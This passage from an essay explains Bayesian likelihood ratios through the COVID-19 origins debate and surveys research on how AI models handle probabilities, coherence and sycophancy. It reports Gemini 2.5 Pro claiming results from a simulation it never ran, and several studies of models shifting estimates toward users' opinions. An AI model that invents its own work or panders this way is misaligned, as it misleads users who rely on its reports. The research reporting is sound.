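Suppose one piece of evidence favours a natural origin and another favours a lab leak. Each has a probability of 0.3 under the hypothesis it favours and a stated probability of 1 in 10,000 under the other. Each likelihood ratio is then 3,000, and they cancel. If both sides make the allowance above for their own possible mistakes, both ratios fall to 49 and still cancel. If only the lab-leak side makes it, the odds are 3,000/49, or about 61 to 1, for a natural origin. That is a probability of 98%, although the evidence on each side is equally strong, because the natural-origin side ignored its own possible mistakes.

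Wilf says this happened in the debate. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complains that his side avoided extreme factors, that Miller didn't, and that the judges ended up with something like an average of the two. The complaint has some basis, because Alexander agrees that the judges mostly accepted Wilf's deliberately low figure for the furin site. If that figure had been a million instead of 20, van Treuren's odds of 320 to 1 for a natural origin would have become about 160 to 1 for a lab leak. But that change would be unfair to Miller unless his figure for the market was also left unadjusted. The judges also deny that the calculations decided their verdicts.

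#### Strong evidence on both sides

Wilf also pointed out that extreme likelihood ratios should rarely appear on both sides of the same dispute. This follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. Suppose that $H$ is true, and take all the possible pieces of evidence that would favour the rival $H'$ by at least $k$ to 1. Each is at least $k$ times as probable under $H'$ as under $H$. Their combined probability under $H'$ can't exceed 1, so their combined probability under $H$ is at most $1/k$. The chance of getting evidence that favours the false hypothesis by 10,000 to 1 or more is therefore at most 1 in 10,000.

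If an analysis has ratios of 10,000 in both directions, either a remarkable coincidence occurred or, more probably, at least one of the ratios is wrong. Alexander lowered some of his own ratios for this reason. He added that coincidences are less remarkable when there are many places to look. If a virus has 50 independent features, each with a 1 in 50 chance of showing a coincidence, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

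### Levin's 14,900 to 1

Andrew Levin, an economist at Dartmouth College, tried to replace guesses with data. His 2025 paper starts from even odds and multiplies four likelihood ratios, all in favour of a lab leak:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The pandemic started in China | 2.3 |
| Within China, it started in Wuhan | 20 |
| Where and when people with no known link to the market fell ill | 27 |
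| Where and when vendors inside the market fell ill | 12 |

The product is about 14,900, which makes a lab leak 99.99% probable. Levin notes that the answer would still strongly favour a lab leak even if the prior odds were 100 to 1 against it.

For the first ratio, he estimated each country's risk of a leak by dividing its number of papers on bat coronaviruses by its income per person, which he used as a rough measure of laboratory safety. China has 43.6% of the world's risk on this measure and 19.4% of the people who live within the range of bats that carry viruses related to SARS, so the ratio is 43.6/19.4, or about 2.3. The risk measure is crude, since Madagascar gets 5.6% of the world's risk with only one paper.

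For the second ratio, Levin put the probability that a Chinese lab leak would happen in Wuhan at 20%, because research institutions there led 22% of the country's papers. He put the probability for a natural outbreak at about 1%, Wuhan's share of China's population. In the debate, Wilf used 1.5% for a similar probability and Miller used 3%, though Miller later said it could be as high as 10% because Wuhan was a hub of the wildlife trade. They compared Wuhan with different regions, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but using 10% in Levin's calculation would reduce the ratio from 20 to 2.

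#### What the other two ratios compare

The third and fourth ratios come from statistical models of where new cases appeared. For the third, Levin divided central Wuhan into squares of about one kilometre and fitted one model for each hypothesis. Both models predict more new cases near earlier cases linked to the market. The lab-leak model also allows the risk to differ between the two sides of the Yangtze, because several of the laboratories were across the river from the market. The lab-leak model fits the data better by a factor of 27.

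That is evidence about two particular models, and either hypothesis could have been modelled differently. The lab-leak model doesn't use the distance to any laboratory, so anything else that spread the virus across the river would improve its fit too. Levin also tested a version of the natural-origin model that leaves out population density, and the ratio against it was 560 million instead of 27. That one modelling choice changed the weight of the same cases by a factor of about 20 million.

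The fourth ratio has a similar weakness. The natural-origin model predicts vendors' cases from how close their shops were to those selling raccoon dogs, the animals most often suspected of carrying the virus. The lab-leak model uses how close the shops were to earlier cases instead. But both hypotheses predict new cases near earlier ones after the first few infections, because the virus would have spread between people in the market whether the first vendor caught it from an animal or a person.

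None of the four ratios covers the link between so many of the early cases and one market, which dominated the debate. The third ratio uses the linked cases only as a starting point for others, and the fourth compares shops within the market. Levin discusses the market link and the furin site only in connection with the prior odds. If his other figures are right and the market cluster deserves Alexander's ratio of 500, the 14,900 to 1 falls to 30 to 1. With Miller's ratio of 10,000, it falls to 1.5 to 1.

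Levin tested his framework on the SARS outbreak, whose natural origin is well established, and got odds of 100 million to 1 against a lab leak. This result is weak support for the framework because he knew what the answer should be and set each of the four numbers behind it at 1 in 100, rather than calculating them from data as he had for COVID-19.

Levin's results for COVID-19 have also changed a great deal. In The Money Illusion's *Three Bayesian estimates* (2024), the economist Scott Sumner reports that in an earlier talk Levin had given odds of 100 million to 1 in favor of a lab leak. Sumner contrasts this with the scientist Michael Worobey's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that the market cluster was a coincidence. Sumner's own estimate was 10 to 1 in favor of a natural origin.

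### Gelman and Weissman on the hypotheses and the data

When a colleague asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether Levin's analysis was sound, he said he didn't know. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), he says the likelihoods are a bigger problem than the priors, because it is unclear what counts as data and because "lab leak" and "market" are broad hypotheses that aren't clearly specified. He stresses that these difficulties aren't specific to Levin's paper and that he hasn't studied the biology.

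Michael Weissman, whose own Bayesian analysis favours a lab leak, agreed in the comments about the broad hypotheses. He divides natural origins into those at the market and all others, and lab leaks into those of modified and unmodified viruses. He also pointed out that Levin tests only the market version of a natural origin.

This can make a large difference. Suppose that 10% of the probability of a natural origin belongs to an infection somewhere else, after which the cases in Wuhan would have looked exactly as they would after a lab leak. Levin's last two ratios, which multiply to 324, then count against only the other 90%. The probability of the case pattern under a natural origin, relative to a lab leak, is

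$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{324} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.103$$

The combined ratio for the case pattern falls from 324 to 9.7, and the total falls from 14,900 to about 450.

Another exchange in the comments concerns what counts as data. Certain enzymes used in genetic engineering cut a genome at particular sequences, and in this virus those sequences form a pattern that Weissman says appears in only about 1 in 600 natural coronaviruses. At first he left the pattern out, because people might have found something suspicious in any genome. He began to count it after drafts of the 2018 proposal turned out to describe a similar design. A critic replied that the same sequences occur in related bat viruses, so they need no special explanation. Weissman accepts that this could raise the probability of the pattern under a natural origin, but to no more than 2.8%. That is about 17 times his original figure,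 and an analyst who shared his earlier doubts would give the pattern no weight.

### Whether the method or the user produces the answer

Wilf accepts that this kind of inference is difficult but says that experience has taught Rootclaim how to do it. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published an updated analysis that gave a lab leak an even higher probability. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five other people and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would persuade many people, but he had no better idea.

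The same test would suit the AI models that Rootclaim is now training. A wide spread of answers would show that the method doesn't determine the result, though agreement wouldn't prove the models right, since they could share Rootclaim's assumptions. For a single verdict on the origin of COVID-19, a user can ask the model how probable the market cluster and the furin site each are under each hypothesis, and how much chance of error it has allowed for in each estimate. If it has reduced a likelihood ratio of a million to 20 for evidence on one side but kept a ratio of 10,000 for evidence on the other, the final percentage mostly reflects that choice.

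## How well AI models calculate with probabilities

Once someone has chosen the hypotheses, prior odds and likelihood ratios, the rest is calculation, which the best recent AI models do almost perfectly when they can reason at length or run code. They are less reliable at giving probabilities that agree with each other, especially when a user asks for them in separate conversations.

### Calculating from given numbers

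To test calculation alone, researchers have to give the model all the information it needs. If a problem leaves something out, they can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from bad calculation or from how the model filled the gap, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Filbry and colleagues built complete problems of this kind around invented proteins, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In one problem, a sample is equally likely to be any of four proteins. Each protein has a known average and spread for a certain property, and measuring that property in the sample gives −1.4657. This result is about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two proteins. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 97% for Xylocorein and 3% for Nebulase.

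Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave 64% and 36% when it had to answer immediately. It gave the more likely option the higher probability, but its answer implies a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 29. With reasoning switched on, so that it could write out its working first, the same model gave exactly the right probabilities.

The same thing happened over sequences of up to six measurements, with the model choosing what to measure. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true protein a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. The three models that supported reasoning stayed close to the exact posterior when they used it. Their remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips and answers cut short when they ran out of room to reason.

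A harder version of the problem has no exact formula, so the only good method is to simulate many random proteins of each kind and see how well they fit the measurements. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro did with one such problem.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
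| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, then reported the results of one it had never run. When told not to simulate, it used a rough argument that ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. No later measurement could have corrected this error, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and got nearly the right answer.

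Not every model invents results like this. Gemma detected that it couldn't run code and approximated instead. Still, a user who reads that an AI adviser "ran 100,000 simulations" should check for a program and its output.

A model can also calculate correctly but answer the wrong question. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines. He asked how probable it was that a battery picked at random would keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging more on batteries from the older line, which were more likely to keep their capacity when charged slowly, so the correct answer is 0.605. When Potash asked for each part of the correct calculation separately, DeepSeek got every part right.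 Models rarely made this mistake, but it is hard to spot because the number is in the table.

Older models get even simple updates wrong. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and asked for the probability of heads on the next flip. If every bias of the coin is equally probable at the start, the right answer after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so 8 heads in 10 flips gives 75%. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

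*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how far a model's odds moved after it was given evidence with the likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities. The two agreed better in larger models, but every model's odds moved too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which should multiply the odds by 10, typically multiplied them by about 3. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and their probabilities came from how likely they were to write particular words, so the result may be weak evidence of how current chatbots behave.

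Some reasoning models make the opposite mistake and overreact to new data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) detects this using the fact that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next update, because if it could, it should already have changed its probability. If a model's probability jumps after each new result and then predictably drifts back, the jump was too large. The reasoning models in that study showed this pattern and mostly overwrote their prior beliefs in the first step.

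### Bets that guarantee a loss

In a long dispute, a user may ask an AI adviser for dozens of probabilities over several days. These should obey at least three rules:

- An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 100%.
- A narrow event is never more probable than a broader event that includes it.
- Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

As with the two overpriced tickets on opposite outcomes, breaking any of these rules makes a guaranteed loss possible. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026. In a separate conversation, it gave an 80% probability that Russia would control at least 75%. Suppose the model bets at those prices on tickets that pay 1, buying "at least 75%" for 0.80 and selling "at least 70%" for 0.60, a net cost of 0.20. If Russia controls at least 75%,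 the model collects 1 and pays out 1. If Russia controls less than 70%, neither ticket pays. The model loses 0.20 in both cases. If the figure is in between, it pays out 1 and collects nothing, so it loses 1.20.

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten sets of forecasting questions for each rule. When they asked every question in a separate conversation, the model's answers broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026, and an 88% probability that it wouldn't. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but the chance of a death toll that "reached four figures" at 10%.

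When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in a single conversation, violations fell to 3 of 30 sets for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models understand the rules but have nothing to keep their answers consistent between conversations.

The high violation rates in separate conversations partly reflect strict scoring. Any deviation counts, so 35% for an event and 66% for its opposite would be a violation. Filbry and colleagues also asked each question only once, with some randomness in the answers. And at least one of the pairs isn't quite equivalent. Qwen 2.5 gave a 70% probability that courts would "block" some postal voting restrictions and 60% that they would "strike down" the restrictions. That counted as a violation, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

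The low rates within a conversation are also less reassuring than they seem, because a model that can see its first answer can subtract it from 100%. If Gemini had started with 35% for a blockade of Taiwan, it could have given 65% for no blockade. If it had instead started with 88% for no blockade, it could have given 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would be coherent, but the probability of a blockade would be nearly three times as high in the first as in the second.

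Earlier models were clearly worse. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' judgements were often incoherent in the same ways as people's. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on claims of uncertain truth, such as whether left-handed people have slightly higher IQs on average. They averaged five answers to each question from GPT-4o to reduce noise, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation still added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases.

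GPT-4o also failed to assign a lower probability to the more specific version of a claim in 34% of cases. Ties count as failures, and models tend to give round numbers, so rounding probably explains some of these failures.

GPT-5 did much better in Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. It took the roles of 553 people who had answered questions at the time about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in the 2020 election, and answered the same questions. Its probabilities for opposite outcomes almost always added up to 100%. It sometimes rated a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than one of its two parts. Unlike people, it never rated a combination as more likely than each of its parts.

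### The law of total probability

Potash tested a rule that is harder to satisfy by subtraction. Suppose two sources report that a textile plant will stay open and one reports that it will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record. In one of his problems, the probability that a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. As with the different causes of an accidental fire, the overall probability is a weighted average:

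$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

This is the law of total probability. An adviser should give the same answer whether a user asks directly about the plant or asks about the newspaper first and combines the answers. Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then measured the gap between the direct and combined answers in log-odds, using natural logarithms. If a model's direct answer was 35% and its other answers implied 30.7%, the gap would be about 0.2. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

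| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Rewording noise | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

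GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. This is much better than what Filbry and colleagues found across conversations, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Potash used newer models and measured the size of each gap instead of counting every deviation. His problems also supplied the relevant records, whereas Filbry and colleagues asked about the future without providing any evidence.

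#### Separating noise from lasting inconsistency

A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question or because its judgements conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, including "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...". If a problem's three gaps are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6, they average zero, which suggests noise from the wording. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the model is probably inconsistent about that problem whatever the wording.

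The average of three noisy gaps is rarely exactly zero, though, even for a model with no lasting inconsistency. Let $\bar{r}_i$ be the average gap for problem $i$ over the three wordings, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings. Noise alone adds about $\sigma^2/3$ to the average of $\bar{r}_i^2$, so Potash subtracts it. For $n$ problems,

$$\text{lasting gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{r}_i^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}$$

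The correction is important because, without it, a perfectly coherent model that was as noisy as Haiku would seem to have a lasting gap of about 0.37. (The lasting gap gives extra weight to large values, so it can exceed the average gap. DeepSeek, for instance, was almost exact on most problems but consistently wrong on a few.)

GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly noise, so averaging several answers to the same problem would reduce it much more than Gemini's. The gaps that would remain after averaging were statistically detectable for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, although the estimates come from only 57 problems and have wide margins of error. These gaps varied from problem to problem instead of leaning consistently in one direction, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not remove them.

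#### Which problems cause trouble

When Potash stated every number in a synthetic problem, all seven models had average gaps of 0.055 or less. Replacing numbers with words like "usually" didn't always produce large gaps. In problems about which of three faults a machine had, six of the seven models still had gaps of about 0.1 or less.

The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts, for example that a certain company is American, that it publishes a certain author and that the author writes about the Cold War. On these claims, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 could mean 50% by one route and 69% by the other. Contested disputes resemble these problems much more than the ones with stated numbers. A lab leak, for example, also requires several linked events, and much of the evidence about it is verbal.

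When a model's gap on a problem was larger, its direct answer also tended to be further from the truth, with a correlation between 0.40 and 0.62 within each model. Some of this is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be wrong. A gap can therefore serve as a warning when nobody knows the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to believe. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually the worse one for Gemini, while the combined answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

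Overall, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When an adviser splits a question into listed steps, people can check each step, but Potash's results give no reason to expect the combined answer to be more accurate than a direct one.

Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent either. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When a different wording of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its gap got neither larger nor smaller. Filbry and colleagues found a large benefit from switching reasoning on, so models seem to need some reasoning but not an unlimited amount.

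### Correct updating from wrong inputs

If a model's likelihood ratios are wrong, updating on them exactly can make its answers worse. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to update on evidence. Some came close to applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own probabilities, while others used rules of thumb that the models had apparently learned. The rules of thumb often did better on the actual task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' underlying picture of the world is wrong.

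An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence each have a true likelihood ratio of 3, but a model assigns each a ratio of 10. Starting from even odds, the correct result is 27 to 1, while exact updating on the model's ratios gives 1,000 to 1. If the model shifts its log-odds only half as far as its ratios imply, it ends up at about 32 to 1, which is close to correct because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting the updating but not the ratios would make the model's odds about 37 times too high.

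This may also help explain why a model's own probabilities beat the programs that combined its likelihoods in Murphy's forecasting test. It weakens the case for having a program multiply whatever ratios a model supplies, although a program at least leaves a record of the ratios. For simple updates, the program may not be needed. Filbry and colleagues used an animal-guessing game to test a published system in which software combines a model's probabilities. Three recent open models guessed about as accurately when they did the whole task without the software.

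High scores on problems with stated numbers therefore show that a model can use a likelihood ratio, but not that it can estimate one. From even odds, Miller's ratio of about 10,000 for the COVID-19 market cluster gives a natural origin a probability of 99.99%, and Wilf's ratio of less than 3 gives it less than 75%. A good current model would calculate both probabilities correctly. The models in the hospital task that Vitali and Banaji used likewise updated sensibly on likelihoods of zero that were plainly wrong.

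Potash's results give a rough measure of how much less accurate the direct answers were when the evidence was verbal. They were off by an average of 0.09 in log-odds on problems with stated numbers and 0.69 on problems with verbal evidence. An error of 0.69 means the odds were wrong by a factor of about 2. Part of this error comes from differences over what "usually" means, since the correct answers depend on hidden numbers behind the words, and a real dispute has no such numbers to settle those differences.

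An adviser that searches for evidence also has to decide what to look for. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning at length greatly improved how well models drew conclusions from evidence, but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather.

### Training models to update correctly

Researchers at Google have had some success training models to handle evidence better. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then finds out which one the user wanted. Over five rounds, the assistant should learn whether the user cares about price, stops, duration or departure time. A program that used Bayes' theorem recommended the right flight 81% of the time by the final round. Ordinary language models did much worse and often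 stopped improving after the first round.

The researchers then trained models on examples from two kinds of teacher. One had access to each user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in early rounds. Models learned more from the Bayesian program. This makes sense because its examples contained reasonable guesses based on the evidence, while the other teacher's contained recommendations more confident than the evidence could justify. If a user picks a cheap direct flight, for example, the choice doesn't show whether they care about the price or the lack of stops.

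After this training, the models made the same choice as the Bayesian program about 80% of the time. They also got better at recommending hotels and online shop products, tasks they weren't trained on, which suggests that they learned something general about updating. However, the test measures recommendations, not stated probabilities, and the method needs a program that can calculate the right response to each piece of evidence. Nobody can write such a program for the origin of COVID-19 without first settling the likelihood ratios that people disagree about.

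Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero, is a more ambitious proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system to estimate the probability that any given statement is true, without giving it goals of its own. The main aim is safety, but the design would also suit an adviser on disputed facts. The training wouldn't reward an answer for its effects after release, such as pleasing the user, so it shouldn't encourage sycophancy.

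The training data would separate claims from facts. Most documents would appear as "this person said this on this date", and the system would have to work out why the person said it. For example, Curveball's account of working on biological weapons would be a statement to explain, and one possible explanation is that he made it up.

Scientist AI could answer a question directly or average over possible explanations, much as Potash combined the answers about the newspaper. Its training would penalise inconsistencies between its probabilities, so the two answers should end up agreeing. Potash designed his test with this in mind. He found lasting gaps, so using Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Haiku 5.5 for the averaging step today would produce errors that repeated sampling can't remove.

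So far, Scientist AI is a set of requirements and arguments, and Bengio and colleagues don't provide an algorithm for labelling the data. They also say its target probabilities can be wrong if the prior is bad, the data are insufficient or the assumptions don't fit the world. Even a perfect version couldn't replace the information about the first COVID-19 cases that China hasn't released.

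## What shifts an AI model's estimates besides the evidence

Suppose a user describes the theft from the office safe to an AI adviser and adds, "I think the bookkeeper took it." The remark is weak evidence if the user knows the staff and none if the user is guessing, so the adviser's estimate should barely change, but some models change theirs a lot. This tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to believe is called sycophancy.

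### How BASIL measures sycophancy

The simplest test is to suggest a wrong answer to a model and count how often the model agrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models from seven families agreed with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average after statements like "I believe the answer is X". This test only works on questions with known answers.

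The coherence check in *BASIL* needs no known answers, because it compares a model's stated posterior with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. With a prior of 20% and a ratio of 6 for the door card, the implied posterior is 60%. To measure sycophancy, BASIL asks for the posterior directly in three ways. The answers in this table are invented:

| Opinion in the question | Stated posterior | Log-odds (natural) | Error |
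|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.62 | 5 points |
| "Emma thinks she did it" | 70% | 0.85 | 10 points |
| "I think she did it" | 80% | 1.39 | 20 points |

The first measure is the total shift in log-odds, here 0.77. Emma's opinion is a control. If an opinion counts as evidence, hers should count about as much as the user's, so the last 0.54 of the shift depends on the opinion being the user's. The second measure is the change in error, here from 5 points to 20. The implied posterior leaves opinions out, so this measure gives them no value as evidence, and a model would also score worse for listening to a well-informed user.

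In BASIL, six small or older models judged how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures find acceptable. All six shifted towards the user's opinion. The total shift ranged from 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is like multiplying the odds by 1.2, to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, which is like multiplying them by 3.2. GPT-4o-mini's total shift was 0.40, but 0.32 of that appeared even when the opinion was a stranger's, so most of its shift had little to do with pleasing the user.

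Before the user gave an opinion, these models' stated posteriors typically missed the implied ones by 20 to 45 percentage points. The user's opinion changed this error by 6 points at most, partly because sycophancy sometimes reduces the error by accident. If the model in the table had started at 45% and the user's opinion had pushed it to 58%, its error would have fallen from 15 points to 2. The user's opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's error by about 10 points where its estimate was already too high, and lowered it by about 10 where the estimate was too low.

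### What recalibration and training achieved

BASIL's recalibration method uses known outcomes to correct the model's priors. It then multiplies the odds of every posterior, stated or implied, by the same factor $c$ as the prior odds. This reduced the average error, whereas correcting only the priors increased it. But it can't reduce sycophancy, because the factor cancels:

$$\log(c \times \text{odds with opinion}) - \log(c \times \text{odds without}) = \log\frac{\text{odds with opinion}}{\text{odds without}}$$

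GPT-4o-mini's shift was 0.40 both before and after the correction. For the same reason, the log-odds gap between the stated and implied posteriors doesn't shrink. The error in percentage points falls only because the correction moves both posteriors closer to 0 or 100%, where the same log-odds gap equals fewer percentage points.

Training did more. One method, BayesSFT, took the 600 answers in which a model's stated and implied posteriors agreed best, and trained it to give those answers whether or not the question contained an opinion. The other, BayesDPO, showed the model pairs of answers and rewarded the one closer to the implied posterior. Both reduced the error of Llama 3.2 1B, the only model trained. Their effect on its shifts was more mixed:

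| | Total shift, one answer | Part specific to the user | Total shift, average of five answers | Part specific to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| BayesSFT | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the extra influence that the user's opinion had on single answers, but the shift caused by a stranger's opinion grew from about zero to 0.66. The model was now swayed almost as much by a stranger as by the user. When the test averaged five answers, the model's total shift was larger than before training.

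### Sycophancy in recent models

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 349 claims about subjects such as health, history and politics. For each claim, two AI models wrote about 32 messages from imaginary users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view. The messages offered no new evidence. AI judges then estimated how strongly each message and the tested model's reply supported the claim. A score of 28 means the model's log-odds move 28% as far as the user's.

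If a user seems 80% sure of a claim, the implied odds are 16 times as high as if the user seems 20% sure. A model with a score of 28 therefore multiplies its own odds by $16^{0.28} \approx 2.2$, as if the user's tone were evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2.

| Model | Score in conversation | Equivalent ratio | Score when given a task | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 2.2 | 70 | 7.0 |
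| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 1.6 | 65 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 1.5 | 34 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 1.2 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 1.1 | 17 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 19 | 1.7 |

All 18 models were more sycophantic when the user assigned a task than when the user asked a question. One task was to make a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number. So asking a model to "Write a report explaining why the bookkeeper is the likely thief" is worse than asking "Who is the likely thief?", and the difference in tone could affect GLM-5.2's estimate more than the door card. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores, because in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by one AI than on messages written by the other.

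A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model rarely changes its answer, whatever the source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions and added a sentence contradicting the model's answer. The sentence was right half the time. When it came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 78% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 21%. When it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool, Sonnet switched in 98% of cases and Opus in 27%. Instructing models to resist the user's opinion also made them follow these better sources less often.

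Telling the models that only a private grader would see the reply did not much change how often they followed the user's wrong answers. This suggests they mostly treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight, which fits GPT-4o-mini's results in BASIL.

### Pushback

A user who objects to an answer may have a good reason, but an objection without one is weak evidence, and repeating it adds nothing. If a model treated three identical objections as independent pieces of evidence, each favoring the bookkeeper's innocence by 2 to 1, its estimate of guilt would fall from 69% to 22% without any new information.

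Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how a single objection changes a model's confidence. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy. Suppose Gemma is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma's odds should fall from 3:1 to about 1.3:1 ($3 \times 0.3/0.7$), which is 56% confidence. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 27%. When the adviser agreed, it moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

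Even when an adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma changed its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

Those figures come from trials that hid Gemma's first answer. When Gemma could see that answer, it changed it after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden, and its confidence rose even when the adviser offered no opinion. Starting a new conversation removes the effect of seeing the first answer, but may make the model more likely to give way to the next objection. Gemma and the other models in the study are now old, but Shapira and colleagues found that newer models also sometimes abandon correct answers after one challenge beginning "Are you sure?"

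### The order of the evidence

The order of the evidence affects some models' answers, although under Bayes' theorem it doesn't affect the final probability. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving the same reports to different places in the text changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 13.8 and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2.

In a follow-up, repeating the relevant facts at the end of the question reduced Qwen's order effect from 41.8 points to 6.6. However, adding irrelevant text of similar length reduced it to 16.0, so the facts themselves accounted for only part of the improvement.

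The order in which a model hears expert opinions can also shift its estimates. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), an AI model playing a paediatrician ended up more or less confident in a diagnosis depending on which specialist it consulted first.

Effects on stated probabilities can be smaller. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis. Of the three models they trained, the one most affected by the order of the results gave extra weight to early evidence. The effect was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26, enough to move a probability from 50% to 56%. Written reasoning reduced this bias.

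They also checked whether a supporting and an opposing result had the same combined weight when shown together as when shown separately. For Qwen3 answering without reasoning, the two totals typically differed by a factor of 5.7. Some of that gap could be legitimate if the results aren't independent, but it is large.

### Which sources the model finds

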